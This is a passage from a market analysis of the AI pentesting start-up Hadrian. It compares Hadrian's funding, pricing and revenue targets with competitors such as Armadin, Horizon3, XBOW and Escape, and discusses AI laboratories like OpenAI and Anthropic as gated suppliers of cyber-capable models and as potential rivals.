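Armadin's March funding was the largest combined seed and Series A round in cybersecurity history, according to Help Net Security's *Armadin secures $189.9 million to counter AI-driven cyber threats*. Help Net Security puts Armadin's total after the October round at $445 million, almost seven times what Hadrian has raised since 2021. Horizon3.ai's valuation rose from $650 million in June 2025 to more than $2 billion in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026). XBOW has raised more than $270 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million*. ChannelNews's article on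 Hadrian's round mentions Fleuret AI, a young Paris company.

RunSybil's round is the closest to Hadrian's in size. Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, reports that RunSybil's lead investor, Vinod Khosla, saw little competition in this part of the market. XBOW (2026) announced its $120 million in funding on the day the article came out.

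### What $40 million can buy

If an employee costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $40 million pays for 100 more people for two years. That is enough to open sales teams in several countries and keep developing Nova. Armadin's October round would pay for more than 600 people over the same period.

The richer companies also have advantages that Hadrian would struggle to copy quickly. Armadin builds custom models that learn from its human attackers. Horizon3 holds FedRAMP High authorisation, which US agencies require for their most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. XBOW has connected its product to Microsoft's security software, so customers can start a test from the Microsoft console their staff already use, which gives them less reason to look for another supplier such as Hadrian.

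The amount a company raises is a poor guide to how widely its product is used. Escape's round was less than half the size of Hadrian's, but Escape claims more than 2,000 security teams as users, compared with Hadrian's 300 enterprises. Neither company publishes how many of these users pay.

Because Hadrian raised a smaller round, it can also satisfy its investors at a lower valuation. Armadin's newest investors make money only if the company becomes worth well over $2.5 billion, while Hadrian's would probably be delighted with $1 billion.

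### The claim to be the only vendor

Escape seems to be a counterexample to Hadrian's claim, in the October announcement, to be the only vendor that combines continuous exposure management and agentic pentesting in one platform. Escape's agents discover a customer's attack surface, test it continuously and help developers fix the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Escape lands $18 million funding to scale AI-driven offensive security automation* (2026), published seven months before Hadrian made the claim. ChannelNews describes Escape's platform as a combination of attack surface management, application testing and pentests run by AI agents.

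The other companies overlap less with Hadrian. Unlike Atlas and Nova, Armadin's agents continue from the edge of a customer's network into its internal systems and cloud accounts. Horizon3 (2026) offers a continuous cycle of attacking, fixing and checking in live networks. XBOW and RunSybil test applications continuously. The funding announcements and news reports about these four companies don't describe an inventory of forgotten systems like Atlas's, though the companies may well offer one.

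Hadrian could perhaps defend the narrower claim that no other company sells both continuous monitoring from outside and single tests on demand in which a person checks every finding. But almost any company is the only seller of its exact product. The bicycle-parts wholesaler would care more about whether Nova finds more flaws when it starts with information from Atlas. Hadrian could test this by running Nova on the same twenty applications with and without that information, but it has not published such a comparison.

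### What competitors charge

Atlas costs $50,000 for 12 months and up to 250 assets, according to its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software. Hadrian's own website doesn't give a price. In the listing, domains, IP addresses and certificates each count as separate assets, so a web shop with its own domain, IP address and certificate would use up three of the 250.

Two competitors charge much less for the same number of assets. AWS Marketplace lists CyCognito at $30,000 and Assetnote at $28,000. Hadrian's price is 79% above Assetnote's. Assetnote's larger contracts are listed at $42,000 for 500 assets and $73,000 for 1,000. The actual price gap may be different, because the companies may count assets differently and large customers often negotiate discounts. Atlas may be worth the difference if its agents remove most of the work of checking alerts.

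$50,000 is a lot for the wholesaler, which has a handful of systems. The same amount could buy it 35 Micro Nova tests at the exchange rate ChannelNews used for the funding round.

Nova also competes with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI penetration testing for $50 per task-hour with no minimum fee. Nova's entry price of €1,250, or about $1,400, would buy 28 task-hours from AWS. AWS counts each task separately, even when they run at the same time, so ten simultaneous tasks would use up the 28 task-hours in less than three hours. A buyer can't tell which service is cheaper without knowing how many task-hours it takes to test a checkout properly.

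CodeAnt AI charges by result. According to Pathak, a CodeAnt employee, customers get low- and medium-severity findings for free and pay to see the high and critical ones. If CodeAnt's agents find nothing exploitable, the customer pays nothing. The seller therefore bears the risk of a test that finds nothing, but it also has a reason to rate a borderline flaw as high. Hadrian earns the same however many flaws Nova finds, so it has no such incentive, but it also has less at stake if Nova misses something.

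### What €100 million would take

Dubey, the SmartFin partner, said in the announcement that his firm supports Hadrian's ambition to build a "nine-figure revenue business", meaning at least 100 million a year. He gave no deadline or currency. ChannelNews reports that Hadrian eventually aims to reach €100 million.

Investors would want this because it could multiply the value of their stake. If Hadrian reaches €100 million ($112 million) in revenue and buyers value it at eight times that, it would be worth about $900 million. If the October investors valued the company at $400 million, their stake would be worth 2.2 times what they paid, and less after dilution from later rounds. If they valued it at $160 million, the stake would be worth 5.6 times what they paid. Venture funds need some returns like the second because many of their investments fail.

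At Nova's entry price, Hadrian would have to sell 80,000 tests a year to earn €100 million. Horizon3, which now has more than 7,000 customers, has carried out 310,000 tests in six years, or about 52,000 a year on average. If each test produced five findings and each finding took fifteen minutes to review, 80,000 tests would require about sixty full-time reviewers, whom Hadrian could afford but would have to find.

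If 300 customers bought 80,000 tests a year, each would buy an average of 267, or about five a week. Few organisations change their applications that often and want a separate test every time. The table shows other ways to reach €100 million at list prices.

| What each customer buys in a year | Revenue per customer | Customers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Micro Nova test every month | €15,000 | About 6,700 |
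| The smallest listed Atlas contract | €44,600 | About 2,200 |
| A Micro Nova test every week | €65,000 | About 1,500 |
| That Atlas contract and a weekly Micro Nova test | €109,600 | About 910 |
| Enough to reach the goal with today's 300 customers | €333,000 | 300 |

Small tests are therefore more useful to Hadrian as a way to win customers than as its main source of income. Most of the revenue would have to come from large Atlas contracts, full application tests, or both.

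Assetnote charges about 2.6 times as much for four times the assets. If Hadrian's prices rise at the same rate, even beyond the sizes Assetnote lists, an Atlas contract worth €333,000 would cover about 4,600 assets. A contract that large is easy to imagine at ABN AMRO, which has tens of thousands of systems, but hard to imagine at a company with 300 employees, the lower end of what Hadrian describes as its typical customer.

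Even if 30 of the 300 customers each paid €1 million, the other 270 would still have to pay an average of €259,000. Hadrian will probably need far more customers as well as larger contracts.

This explains Hadrian's interest in sales partners, which could help it reach companies like the wholesaler without sending a salesperson to each one. A firm that runs security for a hundred small companies can manage them all from one Hadrian account. Hadrian also relies on resellers to adapt its sales to local markets, particularly in the US and the Asia-Pacific region, and invites other software makers to build its technology into their own products.

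Partners want a share of the price, though. If half of Hadrian's €100 million came through partners that kept a quarter of what their customers paid, customers would spend €117 million in total. Hadrian also has to compete for partners. Horizon3 has a partner programme with three levels of benefits, and one of its vice presidents told MSSP Alert that firms that manage security for others are key to its sales strategy.

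Hadrian's contracts make its revenue steadier than per-test pricing suggests. Hadrian advertised Nova at launch as testing without a recurring retainer, but according to Pathak, the subscription renews automatically each year unless either side gives 30 days' notice or the order form says otherwise, and Hadrian can raise its fees in line with European inflation.

### How far away is the goal?

Hadrian doesn't publish its revenue, and outside estimates vary widely. The company's entry in Amsterdam's start-up database gives estimates of $4.4 million for 2022 and $13.5 million for 2023. LeadIQ, which sells data on companies to sales teams, estimates $100 million to $250 million. LeadIQ's estimate is almost certainly wrong, because Hadrian's new investor still describes a nine-figure business as an ambition.

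The lower estimates are more believable, but the one for 2022 looks high. Hadrian had four launch customers in November 2021. To take in $4.4 million in 2022, it would have needed the equivalent of 88 customers paying today's smallest Atlas price for the whole year.

By another rough estimate, Hadrian would earn $15 million a year if each of its 300 enterprise customers paid $50,000. The true figure could be higher, because large customers have far more than 250 assets, or lower, because some of the 300 may pay little or nothing.

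Hadrian's revenue would have to grow about 7.5-fold to go from $15 million to €100 million. That would take five years at 50% growth a year, or about two and a half years at 120%, the growth in recurring revenue that Horizon3 reports for a single year. Companies rarely keep up growth that fast for long, and Hadrian's competitors have much more to spend on sales.

### The laboratories as suppliers

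Hadrian also depends on companies that could become its most serious competitors. Its August list of suppliers shows that it uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft. OpenAI decides what those models will do, and hacking is among the uses it restricts most.

In May 2026 OpenAI launched Daybreak, a security programme with three levels of access. The first offered the general version of GPT-5.5 with the usual safeguards, the second was for verified defensive work, and the third offered the most permissive model for uses such as penetration testing (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation*, 2026). In June OpenAI began letting selected security companies build one of these models into their own products (ITPro, *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*).

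OpenAI expanded the programme on 10 August. Its new model for approved partners, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is less likely to refuse high-risk tasks, including finding zero-days and combining flaws into longer attacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) names sixteen partners, and Hadrian is not among them. Hadrian could still have access, either as one of the partners OpenAI signed earlier or through its own arrangement.

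Anthropic restricts its models in a similar way. In April it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe as a way to help secure the world's most critical software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks as a main reason for not releasing it to everyone.

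These restrictions matter to a company that promises to report only what it has proven. If Nova's model finds a suspicious permission check but refuses to try the attack, the flaw stays unproven, and the customer may never hear of it. A competitor with a more permissive model could prove the same flaw and report it.

Hadrian has some protection because it can switch to another supplier or to a model that anyone can download. Its experience with cheaper models in OpenHack suggests that switching would work for some flaws. But if the most capable hacking models go only to approved companies, approval could become more valuable than a clever harness.

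### The laboratories as competitors

OpenAI has started selling much of what security companies sell. Its *Daybreak* advertises a cycle that starts with an inventory, then finds, validates and fixes flaws. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits, 25 times Hadrian's round.

Investors noticed the threat early in the year, when Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that searches source code for flaws and suggests repairs. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell by more than 10% within days, then mostly recovered, according to Newcomer's *Venture Investors See Big Promise in AI-Native Cybersecurity Startups*. Clayton Petty, an investor at Gradient Ventures, called the threat real but uneven. He considered application security testing products directly exposed to competition from Anthropic.

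Nova tests the security of applications from outside, while Claude Code Security reads their code before a company puts it online. If the wholesaler's developers used such a tool, it might find the missing check that lets Anna read Bram's order, and they could fix it before Nova tested the shop. It wouldn't find the trial shop, because nobody would think to give it the code of a system they had forgotten. The laboratories' tools are therefore a greater threat to Nova than to Atlas.

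Better models also make it easier for others to build a product like Nova. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities on its own, in tasks that would take professionals days. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says that start-ups had working pentesting agents well before Mythos, and that the new models mainly reduced the engineering needed to build one.

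Better models benefit the company that supplies them, but their effect on Hadrian is mixed. Suppose a model finds 16 of an application's 40 flaws by itself and 30 with Hadrian's harness. If a newer model finds 28 by itself and 33 with the harness, Nova has improved, but the harness now helps find only five more flaws, down from 14. Customers might start to wonder why they pay for the harness.

### "Not a pentest"

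Hadrian responded in the title of a May post that a frontier model is not a pentest. In its August guide, it describes agentic pentesting as a coordinated system rather than a single model that does everything.

This describes the product accurately. Someone has to specify what a model may attack. By itself, a model doesn't repeat the test after a repair or produce a report for an auditor with a company's name on it. Even with the best model in the world, the wholesaler's IT manager would need someone to set it up, watch it and check its findings.

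This answer is weaker against competitors that also sell a system. AWS sells complete penetration tests. Cloudflare, which protects websites, has built a service that uses GPT-5.6 Cyber to look for flaws in customers' code. *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* describes agents that search the code, software outside the model that checks each tool call against an access policy, and staff who review the results. Cloudflare also sees which pages receive real traffic and attacks, so it can tell a customer which flaw to fix first. Unlike Hadrian, it can block some attacks while the developers repair the flaw.

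Cloudflare's service is still invitation-only, is limited to existing Cloudflare customers, and requires the source code. Hadrian can test a system as soon as it has permission, whoever hosts it. That independence could be valuable to a company that uses several cloud providers, and customers may also prefer an outside tester to a cloud provider checking its own work.

The laboratories and the start-ups also have financial ties. The Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and the venture firm Menlo Ventures, invested in RunSybil, and Menlo itself invested in Armadin. At least some people close to Anthropic seem to expect a market for specialist companies.

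### Testing firms that adopt agents

OpenAI's sixteen partners include NCC Group and SpecterOps, which sell penetration tests done by people. Their testers can now use models that OpenAI doesn't offer to ordinary customers. Accenture, another partner, has invested in XBOW through its venture arm.

For the wholesaler, a human tester with good agents might be the best choice. The agents could search every page for missing permission checks while the tester thinks about the discounts and returns. A qualified person would be responsible for the report, which avoids the question of whether a card-industry assessor would accept Nova. This would probably cost more than Nova, but testers who finish sooner could charge less than they do now.

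Hadrian hopes to sell to these firms as well as compete with them. A small testing firm without engineers to build its own agents could use Nova for routine work and let its staff focus on harder problems. Large firms with direct access to OpenAI's models have less need for Hadrian.

The forecast most favourable to Hadrian comes from the research firm Gartner. According to Hadrian's August guide, Gartner predicts that by 2030 continuous agentic testing will replace more than half of the "routine point-in-time manual assessments" that companies use to validate their exposures. The guide doesn't give the title of the Gartner report.

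The forecast covers only routine manual tests. If companies now buy 100 manual tests and 60 are routine, the forecast could come true with 31 replaced and 69 still done by people. People would still do most tests for auditors and investigations of unusual systems.

Gartner's forecast also concerns the number of manual tests, while SmartFin's goal concerns revenue. Hadrian puts the cheapest manual tests at about $15,000. A customer that drops one would have to buy nearly eleven Micro Nova tests to spend the same amount. Some will buy that many, because low prices encourage people to test more often. If most buy only three or four, Gartner could be right about 2030, but the companies selling AI-run tests would earn less in total than the manual tests they replaced brought in.
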